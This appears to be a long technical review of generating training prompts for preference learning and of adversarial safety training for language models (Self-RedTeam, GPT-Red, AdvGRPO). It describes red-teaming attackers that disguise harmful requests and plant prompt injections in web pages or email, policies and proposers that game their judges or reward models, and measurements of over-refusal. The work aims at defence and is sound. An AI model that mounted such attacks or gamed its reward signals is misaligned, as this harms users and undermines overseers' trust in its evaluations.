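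Ye and colleagues report a rise from 52.6% to 62.4%, but the higher score comes from training on three times as many prompts. With equal numbers of prompts, the gain is 4.7 points. A run on 60,000 human prompts scored 62.7%, so eva matched it with half as many prompts, at most a third of which came from people. They did not do a run on 30,000 human prompts, so it is unclear how much of eva's gain came from having more prompts.

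### How much selection and rewriting each contribute

Ye and colleagues tested both steps by changing how the second round of DPO obtained its prompts.

| Prompts for the second round | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|
| No second round | 51.6% |
| Drawn by reward gap, not rewritten | 55.3% |
| Largest reward gaps, not rewritten | 56.1% |
| Drawn uniformly and rewritten | 57.5% |
| Drawn by reward variance and rewritten | 54.8% |
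| Drawn by low average reward and rewritten | 56.7% |
| Drawn by high average reward and rewritten | 58.5% |
| Drawn by smallest reward gap and rewritten | 52.3% |
| Drawn by largest reward gap and rewritten (eva) | 60.1% |

Rewriting adds 4.8 points when prompts are already selected by gap, while selection by gap adds 2.6 points to rewriting alone. The 4.8-point gain probably overstates the value of new wording. The runs without rewriting trained only on the selected subset, a quarter of the 10,000 prompts under the standard settings, and the policy had already trained on those prompts in the first round. The advantage of rewriting may therefore come partly from having more prompts.

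The second figure is close to what chance could produce with one run per method. The 7.8-point difference between drawing prompts with large gaps and prompts with small ones is stronger evidence that selection matters. That difference fits the account of saturation if rewrites of a saturated prompt tend to be saturated too.

The poor result for variance is hard to explain. Guo and colleagues found that prompts with high preference variance were particularly useful for DPO. Ye and colleagues argue that variance measures something different from the gap, and they report only a weak correlation between the two. But if both are calculated from the same six rewards, they can't differ much, because the standard deviation of six numbers is always between 29% and 50% of their range. Two prompts with equal variance can therefore have gaps that differ by a factor of at most about 1.7.

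The two measures give different sampling weights. Variance grows with the square of the gap, so a prompt with twice the gap gets roughly four times the weight, which concentrates training on fewer prompts. But when Ye and colleagues ranked prompts by gap and rewrote only the top ones, the policy still reached 59.5%, so concentration alone does not seem to explain a five-point loss. Repeated runs would show whether variance is a poor guide for choosing prompts or this result was due to chance.

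The rewriting instructions mattered about as much as the choice of prompts. When Ye and colleagues replaced Evol-Instruct with Self-Instruct, the win rate fell from 60.1% to 57.2%. Instructions that asked only for more complex prompts gave 60.6%, and instructions that asked for better ones gave 58.7%. Asking for complexity may have worked well partly because Arena-Hard consists of difficult requests.

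### Drift towards mathematics and code

Over three rounds, eva's prompts shifted towards mathematics and coding. Ye and colleagues see this as a useful curriculum, in which the creator concentrates on what the policy still has to learn. They used a version of Gemini to rate the prompts' complexity and quality from 1 to 5. Average complexity rose from 2.90 to 3.98, and average quality from 3.18 to 3.73.

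The shift could follow from the selection rule alone. Suppose 10% of the prompts are about mathematics, their reward gaps are twice as large as those of the other prompts, and rewriting never changes a prompt's subject. If each new set consists entirely of rewritten prompts, the share of mathematics rises to 18%, 31% and 47% over three rounds and eventually approaches 100%. Drawing 20% of each set from the original prompts slows the rise to 17%, 25% and 34%, and the share levels off at about 65%.

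The gaps should shrink as the policy gets better at mathematics, which would slow the drift. But large gaps don't necessarily mean that the policy has more to learn. Scores for mathematical answers may vary more just because the reward model separates good answers from bad ones more clearly in mathematics than in advice about a difficult conversation.

The evidence that the drift improved the model's mathematics is mixed. Ratings for coding, mathematics and reasoning rose on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories. On GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, Ye and colleagues report a score of 24.6% before training, the same after one round of DPO, and 24.3% after eva. The score was slightly higher after eva combined with SPPO (25.4%) than after SPPO alone (24.8%).

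A policy that specialises in difficult technical requests could improve on Arena-Hard while changing little on ordinary requests. The small gain on AlpacaEval fits this explanation, but new human prompts produced the same pattern, so the benchmarks or the training method may be the cause. A direct test would measure performance by subject on a sample of real requests after each round.

### Rewrites that no user would send

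Rewriting can also change a prompt's style. In one example from Ye and colleagues, the original request begins, "Write me the code for a distributed transaction manager." The first rewrite begins less naturally, "Craft a suite of syntax for a distributed transaction coordinator." The fourth changes the task itself and asks for a flowchart about managing cloud services, followed by code in a different programming language.

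For online eva, the researchers told the rewriting model that its prompts must sound like a real user's. In some instructions, they also asked it to imagine a user with a different background or to move the idea to another subject. These additions could increase variety, but the experiments do not test whether people would find the resulting prompts realistic.

The simplest safeguard is to keep training on real prompts as well. Ye and colleagues varied the share of generated prompts in each batch until the original prompts ran out. Shares of 25%, 50% and 75% gave Arena-Hard win rates of 61.3%, 62.4% and 62.0%. The differences are small, so a developer can probably keep half of each batch real without losing much on the benchmark. However, keeping real prompts ties training to the original dataset, which may be out of date.

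### JODP: the same problem with a different hint

A developer can avoid some of this drift by keeping the problem fixed and changing only the guidance that comes with it. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe a version called JODP in *Joint Optimization of Training Data and Policy in RLHF*. The policy writes several hints for a problem, such as a list of principles for a good answer. The program picks a hint, adds it to the problem and samples responses. It then scores the responses and updates the policy as if the hint had not been there, so the policy learns to answer well without it.

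To choose among hints, JODP uses a standard rule for balancing proven options against little-tested ones. It picks the hint $S$ with the highest value of

$$\bar{R}(S) + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n(S)}}$$

where $\bar{R}(S)$ is the average reward with that hint, $n(S)$ is the number of times the program has used it, $N$ is the total number of choices so far, and $c$ sets the amount of exploration. Suppose $c = 1$ and $N = 100$. A hint with an average reward of 6 after 50 uses gets a value of 6.4. One with an average of 5.5 after only two uses gets 7.6, so the program tries that one next.

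Hints could help with prompts that are saturated because the policy always answers them badly. Razin and colleagues showed that example answers can get learning started on such prompts, and with a good hint the policy may be able to write the examples itself. But JODP cannot close a coverage gap, because the set of problems never changes.

JODP's training is not quite on-policy, although Yu and colleagues state that computing the update without the hint keeps it so. The policy wrote the responses with the hint and might rarely produce them without it. An exact correction would weight each response by its probability without the hint divided by its probability with it, but JODP's algorithm does not do this. The method is closer to training the policy to imitate the better responses it gives with the hint.

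The algorithm also uses the same hint for every response in a group. GRPO compares responses only within their group, so a hint that improved every response equally would provide no signal. A diagram in the paper shows several hints for each problem, which would solve this if the responses to different hints were compared in one group.

The experiments used 2,000 safety prompts, 16 responses to each prompt and about 30 training steps. The main test was XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts, many of which sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones. The score is 100 minus both the percentage of safe prompts the model refuses and the percentage of unsafe prompts it answers.

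| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with JODP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 73.7 | 77.7 | 81.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.6 | 78.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 78.0 | 74.5 | 81.1 |

Yu and colleagues report improvements of 3.4 to 6.6 points over GRPO, but their figures show a gain of only 2.4 points for Qwen3-8B. For Qwen3-4B, the 3.4-point gain amounts to six fewer refusals of safe prompts and two fewer answers to unsafe ones. In the largest gain, for Qwen2.5-7B, 3.5 points offset a drop under ordinary GRPO. The JODP results for Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B are identical on four of the six underlying percentages, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

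GPT-4 also compared the trained models' answers on MT-Bench with those of the untrained models. JODP raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate from 48.2% to 65.1%, but raised Qwen3-4B's only from 55.1% to 56.1%. The method added less than 1% to the computation, because the policy writes hints only once per small batch, but the evidence for it comes from small differences on small tests.

Zhang, Chen and Stadie apply a related idea to system prompts in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*. They sample responses under several system prompts at once, update the model, and have a language model alter and combine the system prompts for the next step.

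### Generating tasks with checkable answers

Some systems start without any human prompts. In Absolute Zero and R-Zero, one copy of a model proposes tasks and another tries to solve them. The proposer earns a reward for tasks that the solver gets right only some of the time, much as eva favours prompts that produce both good and bad responses.

*Learning What to Practice* (2026) compares how these systems check their answers. Absolute Zero generates tasks about programs and runs code to check solutions. R-Zero generates mathematics questions without known answers, so it samples several solutions and treats the most common answer as correct. Agent0 extends this approach to tasks that need tools and rewards the proposer for tasks that make the solver use them.

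Majority voting becomes less reliable as questions get harder. Suppose the solver answers a question nine times and all its wrong answers are the same. If each answer has an 80% chance of being right, the majority is right 98% of the time. If the chance is 60%, the majority is right 73% of the time, and at 40%, only 27%. The vote is more reliable when the wrong answers differ from one another.

The level of agreement among the solver's votes also doesn't show whether the majority answer is right. A solver that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 40% of the time both produce votes that split about 60 to 40. A proposer rewarded for the solver's uncertainty gets the same reward in both cases, although in the second the solver usually trains on a wrong answer. As the proposer moves to harder questions, the share of wrong labels can grow without a change in the measured uncertainty.

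*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) reports that systems of this kind improve quickly at first but often collapse after a few rounds, because the proposer drifts towards trivial or unsolvable tasks. According to a review, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), one systematic study found that avoiding collapse depends on both controlling which tasks enter the training set and tying the reward to something outside the model. The study concluded that collapse is the normal outcome when either fails.

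### Repetitive tasks

A proposer can also end up writing the same kind of task repeatedly. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) finds that R-Zero's proposer stagnates early in training, at about the time the solver stops improving. The timing suggests a connection but does not show which causes the other. Vocabulary dropout is meant to keep the proposer's questions varied.

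R-Zero penalises questions with similar wording, but a proposer can easily avoid the penalty by posing the same problem in different words. A question about the speed of a train that covers 120 kilometres in two hours shares few words with one about how many pages a printer produces each minute if it prints 120 in two minutes, but both need the same division. Existing measures of variety also compare questions only within the current batch, so a proposer can return to old kinds of question in later rounds. *R-Diverse* (2026) identifies both weaknesses and proposes a remedy for each.

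Both weaknesses would also affect preference training. Eva has no explicit penalty for repetition, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting one prompt at a time may limit variety. They suggest giving the rewriting model several prompts at once. When they generated more new versions of each selected prompt in online eva, the Arena-Hard win rate rose by 0.3 to 0.7 points, a gain too small to show that variety caused it.

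### Open-ended tasks and self-made judgements

Eva's selection rule already works with preference rewards, and developers could also add a memory of earlier prompts, as the systems for checkable tasks do. Those systems' methods for checking answers are harder to transfer. No program can verify an apology to a colleague, and majority voting fails because two good apologies will almost never be identical.

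Source documents can supply some of the missing information. SPICE, another system that *Learning What to Practice* describes, generates its questions and reference answers from documents. *SCOPE* (2026) uses a similar approach for open-ended tasks. Its proposer searches a collection of documents and writes a task based on what it finds. A fixed copy of the starting model then reads the source document, writes a grading guide, and uses it to score the solver's responses.

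The judge in *SCOPE* also rejects poor tasks before the solver sees them. Without these checks, the proposer wrote generic tasks unrelated to the document, because these could still earn it a reward. The judge also tended to score longer responses higher, so *SCOPE* had to control length to keep the solver's responses from growing longer. Basing tasks on a document makes facts easier to check, but whether the tasks resemble real requests still depends on which documents the developer chooses.

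Ye and colleagues suspect that eva's gains shrink partly because harder prompts make it more difficult for the solver to produce a good response and for the reward model to recognise one. When they had the solver improve its best response before each DPO update, the Arena-Hard win rate rose from 60.1% to 61.9%. A larger reward model raised it by only 0.2 points with DPO. With SPPO, replacing a reward model of 0.4 billion parameters with one of 8 billion raised it by 1.3 points. They did not run ordinary DPO or SPPO with the larger reward models, so better rewards may help other methods at least as much as they help eva.

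*J-Zero* (2026) trains the judge along with the proposer and the solver. The judge learns from pairs of responses ranked by how each was produced, because learning from its own scores could reinforce its mistakes. For example, the solver's answer ranks above the proposer's, and an answer that the solver built up from parts of the task ranks above one it wrote in a single attempt.

*J-Zero* reports an average lead of 8.0 points over competing methods on tasks without checkable answers, and 4.2 points on tasks with them. The system kept improving for at least ten rounds, while competing methods got worse after two. Further analysis identified the changing judge as the main reason. This is the most encouraging evidence that a system can keep generating useful open-ended tasks, but the method depends on the assumed order of the pairs usually being right. Splitting a task into parts may improve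 a project plan but spoil a short poem. If the assembled answers are also longer, the judge may learn to reward length, and the solver will then learn to write long answers whether or not users want them.

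## Does training against an adaptive adversary make a model safer than a fixed set of attacks?

In experiments so far, models trained against an adversary that adapts to them have usually resisted more attacks than models trained on fixed prompts. The advantage is clear on some tests but absent on others. Part of it may come from stronger attacks in the training data, whether or not those attacks change during training.

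### Why stored attacks lose their value

Like other prompts, safety prompts saturate, which happens when the model refuses a stored harmful request every time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed the training program in *Be Your Own Red Teamer* around this saturation. The program stores attacks that succeeded, retries them on the current model, and deletes those the model now handles.

People who attack a model respond to each repair by searching for another weakness, so the earlier argument that a better policy does not change the next prompt fails here. A fixed set of attacks can saturate and develop a coverage gap at the same time.

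### How co-training works

In co-training, one model writes difficult prompts, another (the policy) answers them, a judge scores the result, and training updates both models. The prompt writer is rewarded when the policy fails, whereas Eva's prompt writer favours prompts that the policy can learn from.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-RedTeam, in which a single language model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request to make it harder to handle correctly, and the defender answers the rewritten request. In both roles, the model first writes out reasoning that the other role can't see. A classifier called WildGuard then labels whether the request was harmful, whether the response was harmful, and whether the defender refused.

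The defender's reward has two main parts. One depends on whether its response was harmless, and the other on whether it refused a harmful request or answered a harmless one. The attacker receives the negative of each, so the game is zero-sum. If each part is worth one point, the rewards are as follows.

| Request | Response | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | 2 |
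| Harmless | Harmless answer | 2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | 0 | 0 |

If every request were harmful, a defender could get the maximum score by refusing everything. When half the requests are harmless, refusing everything scores only 1 point on average, while a defender that tells the two kinds apart scores 2. Liu and colleagues therefore started from 26,000 requests, half of them harmless, and gave the attacker an extra reward for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless.

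Wang and colleagues trained on harmful goals alone and rewarded only safety. Training cut the success rates of six kinds of attack on a 7-billion-parameter model from between 39% and 95% to between 1.3% and 3.0%. A model that refused every request would have even lower rates, so these results don't show whether the trained model still answers harmless requests.

### What the equilibrium theorem guarantees

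Liu and colleagues support their method with a theorem about an idealised version of the game:

$$\min_{\pi_A}\,\max_{\pi_D}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_A,\; y \sim \pi_D(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Here $\pi_A$ is the attacker, which chooses the prompt $x$, and $\pi_D$ is the defender, which chooses the response $y$. The theorem states that, under three assumptions, the defender responds safely to every possible prompt. First, an unsafe response scores −1, a safe one at least 0, and a plain refusal exactly 0. Second, the judge correctly identifies which responses are safe. Third, the players have reached a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither can gain by changing only its own.

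To prove this, suppose that at equilibrium the defender gives an unsafe response to some prompt. The attacker could hold the defender's score to −1 by sending that prompt every time, so the defender's equilibrium score can be at most −1. But the defender could score 0 by refusing every prompt. It would gain by changing its policy, so the pair of policies is not an equilibrium.

Training does not provide this guarantee. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem describes an equilibrium but does not show that training reaches one. They stopped training after 200 steps, and the attacker could only rewrite the requests it received, so it did not search all possible prompts.

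The rewards used in training also differ from those in the theorem. Liu and colleagues treat the extra rewards, such as the one for faithful rewriting, as limits on which policies the players may use, so the guarantee covers only attackers that stay within those limits. Another difference appears in the last row of the table. If the two parts of the reward are equally large, a harmful answer to a request labelled harmless scores the same as a refusal, so the proof does not rule out the harmful answer.

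The proof also assumes that the defender has one fixed response to each prompt, but language models sample their responses. Suppose the defender answers some prompt with a good response, scoring 0.5, 90% of the time and an unsafe response, scoring −1, the other 10%. Its average score is 0.35. If the attacker can already limit the defender's average score to 0 with another prompt, it has no reason to send this one, and the defender has no reason to improve on it. The attacker and defender can therefore be in equilibrium even though one in ten responses to this prompt is unsafe.

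### Self-RedTeam compared with static prompts

To test whether the adversary helps, Liu and colleagues also trained the same models only as defenders, on a static prompt set. Both with and without the adversary, they added supervised training on the starting model's own answers to ordinary requests, to preserve its conversational ability. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on WildJailbreak, a test of synthetic attacks, and DAN, a test of attacks that people had shared online.

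| Model | WildJailbreak: before | Static | Self-RedTeam | DAN: before | Static | Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6 | 65.5 | 53.9 | 51.7 | 32.8 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 | 56.6 | 48.9 | 39.0 | 21.4 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 | 21.7 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 25.9 | 21.4 | 54.0 | 23.0 | 23.9 |

On WildJailbreak, Self-RedTeam beat static training by 4.5 to 13.3 points. It also led on WildGuardTest for all four models, by 0.8 to 5.5 points. On HarmBench it led for two models and trailed slightly for the other two, and on DAN it had no advantage. The training requests also came from WildJailbreak, so the largest gains were on the test most closely related to the training data.

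The static set was also a weak baseline, because it appears to have contained only plain requests, with none of the disguises used in the tests. Self-RedTeam's defender trained on an even mix of plain and rewritten requests. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of training on disguised requests from the effect of changing the disguises as the defender improved. A better control would have the starting model rewrite the requests once, before training, and then keep them fixed.

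Liu and colleagues also tested the trained models with three automated attackers that adapt their attacks to the target model. Against the 14-billion-parameter model, two attackers' success rates fell from 21.8% to 10.8% and from 17.0% to 10.5%. The third attacks over several turns, and its success rate fell only from 76% to 66% on 50 harmful goals. Self-RedTeam's own attacker writes a single message, so the defender didn't train against attacks that build up over a conversation. These figures compare Self-RedTeam with the untrained models, so they don't show whether static training would have done as well.

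### GPT-Red: the same idea on a large scale

OpenAI has applied self-play to prompt injections, instructions that an outsider plants in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user's wishes. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker, starting from GPT-5.5, with about as much computation as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a production model. They describe this as the largest safety training run on record.

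The training program takes an ordinary task, often an agentic one, and lets the attacker alter one piece of material that a real outsider might control. The attacker can test versions on the defender before submitting one. The defender is rewarded for both resisting the attack and completing the original task, so it can't succeed by refusing to work.

In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed language model, a fixed model that could test its attacks on the defender first, and a model that learned through self-play. The defender facing the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out tests. The fixed models also wrote new attacks, so this is a fairer test of adaptation than a comparison with stored requests. The result suggests that training the attacker makes the defender more robust than fresh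 prompts alone do, at least for the direct prompt injections tested.

Keeping the attacks varied required more than one defender. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. If there are three defenders, each weak against a different kind of attack, an attacker that always uses the same kind succeeds a third of the time, while one that first identifies each defender's weakness can succeed every time. In a run with nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to adapt to its target.

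Wallace and colleagues then trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red. They held out the strongest attacks, one dataset from each broad type of task, and all agentic coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every held-out group, and 89% in the group where it did best. When GPT-Red attacked it in scenarios from a 2025 red-teaming competition, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the attacks human competitors had written for the contest, although stored attacks from 2025 are weaker evidence of what a determined person would find today.

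These results support training on strong, varied attacks, but they don't show that the attacks have to adapt during the run. Wallace and colleagues divided GPT-Red's attacks into a weaker half for training GPT-5.6 and a stronger half for testing it. This suggests that the attacks were stored, which would make them a static set for that run even though an adaptive attacker had produced them. The comparisons are also with earlier GPT models, which differ from GPT-5.6 in many other ways. GPT-Red was trained less on images, multi-turn conversations and requests for forbidden content, so the results provide less evidence about those.

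### When the adversary repeats itself

A month before GPT-Red appeared, Microsoft researchers published *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Their method, AdvGRPO, trains separate attackers and defenders with GRPO, updating each in turn for ten steps. The attackers became very successful but tended to lose variety, using a small number of disguises for nearly every goal.

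This happens because the reward in the usual objective doesn't favour variety. Suppose an attacker starts out using two disguises equally often, and the first succeeds 60% of the time and the second 40%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula for $\pi^*$ gives the first disguise a probability of 88%. Without a KL penalty, the best policy would use only the first.

Once the defender learns to resist the first disguise, the attacker should benefit more from using the second. But the attacker can only learn this if it still sometimes tries the second disguise. If it now does so in only one attempt in 1,000, a group of eight attempts will include that disguise less than 1% of the time.

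Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two ways to keep the attacker's choice of words more random. They measured variety as the average distance between numerical representations of attacks on the same goal. One method raised variety from 0.30 to 0.34 but reduced the attacker's success rate from 84% to 73%. The other changed neither. Even where the wording varied more, the strategies remained much the same. They suggest rewarding new strategies directly or training against a varied pool of defenders, which is close to what OpenAI did.

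Self-RedTeam found that attacks stayed varied against a single defender with self-play. No tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks, compared with 86% for one tactic when Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender. This conflicts less than it seems to with the results of Bullwinkel and colleagues, who made their detailed measurements on attackers trained against a fixed GPT-4.1. Their co-training also began with an attacker that had already trained alone, so it may have lost variety before the defender started to learn.

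A changing defender may help preserve variety in attacks, but it doesn't guarantee it. In OpenAI's early runs, attackers lost variety even though their single defender was learning too. Self-RedTeam differs from those runs in several other ways, including its algorithm and its reward for staying faithful to thousands of different requests, and no experiment has varied these one at a time.

### Attacks that the adversary never wrote

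An adversary that uses a narrow range of attacks could leave the defender unprepared for others. AdvGRPO's best defender, a 7-billion-parameter model, gave harmful responses to 1.7% of the attacks in WildGuardTest but 24.0% of those in DAN. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the attacker's lack of variety may be the reason. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training a defender against a more varied attacker. The untrained model was also weaker on DAN, giving harmful responses to 39.3% of its attacks compared with 23.7% of those in WildGuardTest.

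The strength of the attacker also seems to matter. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter attacker with a 14-billion-parameter one reduced the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on the defender from 31.7% to 21.2%. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the stronger set-up varied by about five percentage points. Starting with an untrained attacker raised the average attack success rate from 21.8% to 32.1%, with very large differences between runs. The researchers attribute this to early attacks being too weak to teach the defender much, which is another case of saturation.

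The defender can also train for too long. Bullwinkel and colleagues stopped training once the attacker's reward had levelled off, because they expected further steps only to overfit the defender to the attacker's few strategies. For the same reason, a defender's success rate against the attacker it trained with is a poor measure of safety. Self-RedTeam's defender came close to 100% on harmlessness during training, but 37% of WildJailbreak attacks still succeeded against even the largest model.

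### What happens to helpfulness

Harmless prompts in the training mix reduce unnecessary refusals but do not always prevent them. When Liu and colleagues left out the private reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to 2.4% of the attacks in WildJailbreak, but it answered only 53% of the dataset's harmless requests that resemble attacks. With the full method, it answered 94% of those requests, but 21% of the attacks succeeded.

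A model can get worse at conversation even when it rarely refuses. Self-RedTeam without the added supervised training lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval from 36.9% to 21.0%. The adaptive adversary was probably not the cause, because training on a fixed set of attacks lowered the win rate to 22.5%, while self-play without private reasoning left it at 37.7%. Adding supervised training restored the win rate to 38.1%, but the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 27% to 37% on WildJailbreak and from 4% to 11% on DAN.

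That model also became worse at following exact instructions. On IFEval, where a program checks requirements such as length and format, the model met all the requirements in 80% of prompts before training and 74% afterwards. Static training with the same supervised addition had almost the same effect, so the adversary does not seem to have caused this loss either.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compare several methods on Qwen2.5-7B, including AdvGame, which trains two separate models on preferences between responses. The first two columns of figures show successful attacks, and the last two show how many harmless requests the model answered.

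| Training | WildGuardTest attacks | DAN attacks | Harmless, XSTest | Harmless, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 39.3% | 95.6% | 99.2% |
| Self-RedTeam | 22.0% | 36.6% | 82.8% | 98.4% |
| AdvGame | 1.2% | 10.3% | 81.2% | 94.4% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 2.0% | 25.7% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 1.7% | 24.0% | 93.6% | 88.8% |

AdvGame gave the best protection but refused more of XSTest's harmless prompts than AdvGRPO did. A stronger attacker made AdvGRPO's defender safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests that look like attacks. AdvGRPO's scores on tests of general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. Rankings of the methods are less certain, because the figures for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame come from AdvGame's developers. Their figures show Self-RedTeam answering 82.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts, while Liu and colleagues report 96.0%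 for their own version of the model.

### One judge for both sides

Any reward can contain errors, and an adaptive adversary searches for some of them. Suppose the defender fails on 1% of attacks, and the judge wrongly marks 2% of its safe responses as harmful. About two-thirds of the adversary's wins are then false alarms, and the adversary learns to produce more of them. Wallace and colleagues saw something similar even when a program checked the responses. Their adversaries often exploited ambiguous rules, under which a reasonable response counted as a violation.

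If the judge fails to detect some kind of harm, training neither rewards the attacker for provoking it nor penalises the defender for causing it. The rewards then give neither model any push to change, and the training scores look excellent despite the harm. AdvGRPO is vulnerable to this because GPT-4.1 supplies all the training rewards for both models, although other classifiers score the final tests.

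Liu and colleagues checked whether their results depended on WildGuard by training Qwen2.5-7B with a different classifier, Qwen3Guard, and still testing it with WildGuard. The success rate of WildJailbreak attacks fell to 44.1%, compared with 48.9% after training with WildGuard. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on using the same classifier for training and testing. This check would not detect harms that both classifiers miss, but people could look for those by reading a sample of the responses that both had passed.

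## Can the reward model be trusted on prompts it was not trained on?

When the policy is trained on new prompts, the reward model has to score the responses to them. If those prompts are unlike the ones in the comparison data, the scores may be wrong, and the policy will learn from the errors. In their work on eva, Ye and colleagues assume that the reward is correct and stays fixed during training. They acknowledge that eva can generate prompts outside the reward model's training distribution, and they leave continual training of the reward model to future work.

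### Errors from new prompts and errors from new responses

A reward model's input is a prompt together with a response, and the probability of meeting a given input is $p(x)\,\pi(y \mid x)$. Let $e(x,y)$ be the size of the reward model's error on that input. If the prompt distribution changes from $p$ to $p'$ and the policy from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, the average error changes by

$$\sum_x \big[p'(x) - p(x)\big]\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[e(x,y)] \;+\; \sum_x p'(x)\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi'}[e(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[e(x,y)]\Big)$$

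The first sum is the effect of changing the prompts while the old policy still answers them, and the second is the effect of the new policy's responses. The first sum is zero when the prompt set is static and also supplied the comparisons used to train the reward model. A dynamic set can make both sums large, but most published remedies address only the second.

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, measured the two effects separately. They tested a small reward model trained to compare English summaries, after translating the source texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred summary higher, so guessing gives 50%.

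| Source text (prompt) | Summaries (responses) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% |

Translating the prompts lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, and translating the responses lowered it by 6.6. The small drop for prompts probably understates the danger of new ones. A summary that was better in English is still better when the source text is in French, whereas a new kind of task can change what makes a response good. LeVine and colleagues also replaced words in the prompts at random, and accuracy fell less than they expected even when every word was random. The reward model could evidently pick many of the better summaries without a usable source text, perhaps by their style. If so, it could favor a wrong answer on a new prompt because that answer is more polished.

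### Accuracy on unfamiliar prompts

Researchers usually report a reward model's accuracy on comparisons it did not see in training, as defined in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025). These comparisons can still come from the same collection as the training data and involve the same kinds of prompt. Razin and colleagues add that a benchmark can mislead when its prompts differ from the policy's training prompts or its responses differ from the policy's own, because during policy training the reward model scores only the policy's responses to those training prompts.

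*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts. About 70% were unreleased messages from real users, and the researchers checked that none overlapped with 20 widely used benchmarks. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

New prompts can't account for all of that drop, because the test format also changed. In the older test, the reward model picks the better of two responses, while in the new one it must, for most prompts, pick the single correct response out of four. A reward model that ranks a correct response above a wrong one 90% of the time would pick it out of four only 73% of the time if its errors were independent. Malik and colleagues also chose harder subjects for the new test.

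The best reward model averaged 84.1% across subjects, with 96.7% on safety but only 66.3% on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". Several others in the top 20 scored around 40% on such instructions. The average is therefore a poor guide to how a reward model will do on a new kind of prompt. One collection of training comparisons helped most with safety and staying on topic, and another helped most with factual accuracy. Combining them gave a better average for every base model.

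Malik and colleagues then trained a policy with PPO against 17 of the reward models. Those with benchmark scores between 49.8% and 68.5% produced similarly good policies, as long as they suited the policy and its prompts. Results dropped significantly when the reward model was trained on one collection and the PPO prompts came from another, and even more when the reward model and the policy came from different base models. The two collections also differ in their responses and labels, so the first drop may not be due to prompts alone. But the results show that a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a reward model will be useful for a given prompt set.

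### Why a reward model goes out of date

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyses the second source of error, new responses to old prompts. Let $\pi_1$ be the supervised model that wrote the responses in the comparison data, and $\pi_i$ the policy at a later stage. With unlimited data, ordinary training finds the reward parameters that best fit $\pi_1$'s responses, but the next policy update needs those that best fit $\pi_i$'s. The two generally differ, so the estimate is inconsistent, meaning that adding more comparisons of $\pi_1$'s responses does not bring it to the right value.

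As in Gopalan and colleagues' result for DPO, this can happen only if the model is too limited to express the true reward. Ackermann and colleagues assume that the model generally is too limited, which is surely right for a network that has to approximate human judgement.

Their correction is importance weighting. Each stored comparison counts in proportion to how much more likely the current policy is to write that pair of responses:

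$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w \mid x)\;\pi_i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\;\pi_1(y_l \mid x)}$$

Suppose a policy writes either a short or a long response to a prompt. The reward model's only parameter is a bonus for including a worked example, and every comparison is between a response with an example and one without. The original policy wrote short responses 90% of the time, and the current policy writes them half the time. The preferences in the table are invented.

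| Pair | Stored pairs | People who prefer the one with an example | Weight | Pairs after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both short | 810 | 80% | 0.31 | 250 |
| One of each | 180 | 50% | 2.78 | 500 |
| Both long | 10 | 20% | 25 | 250 |

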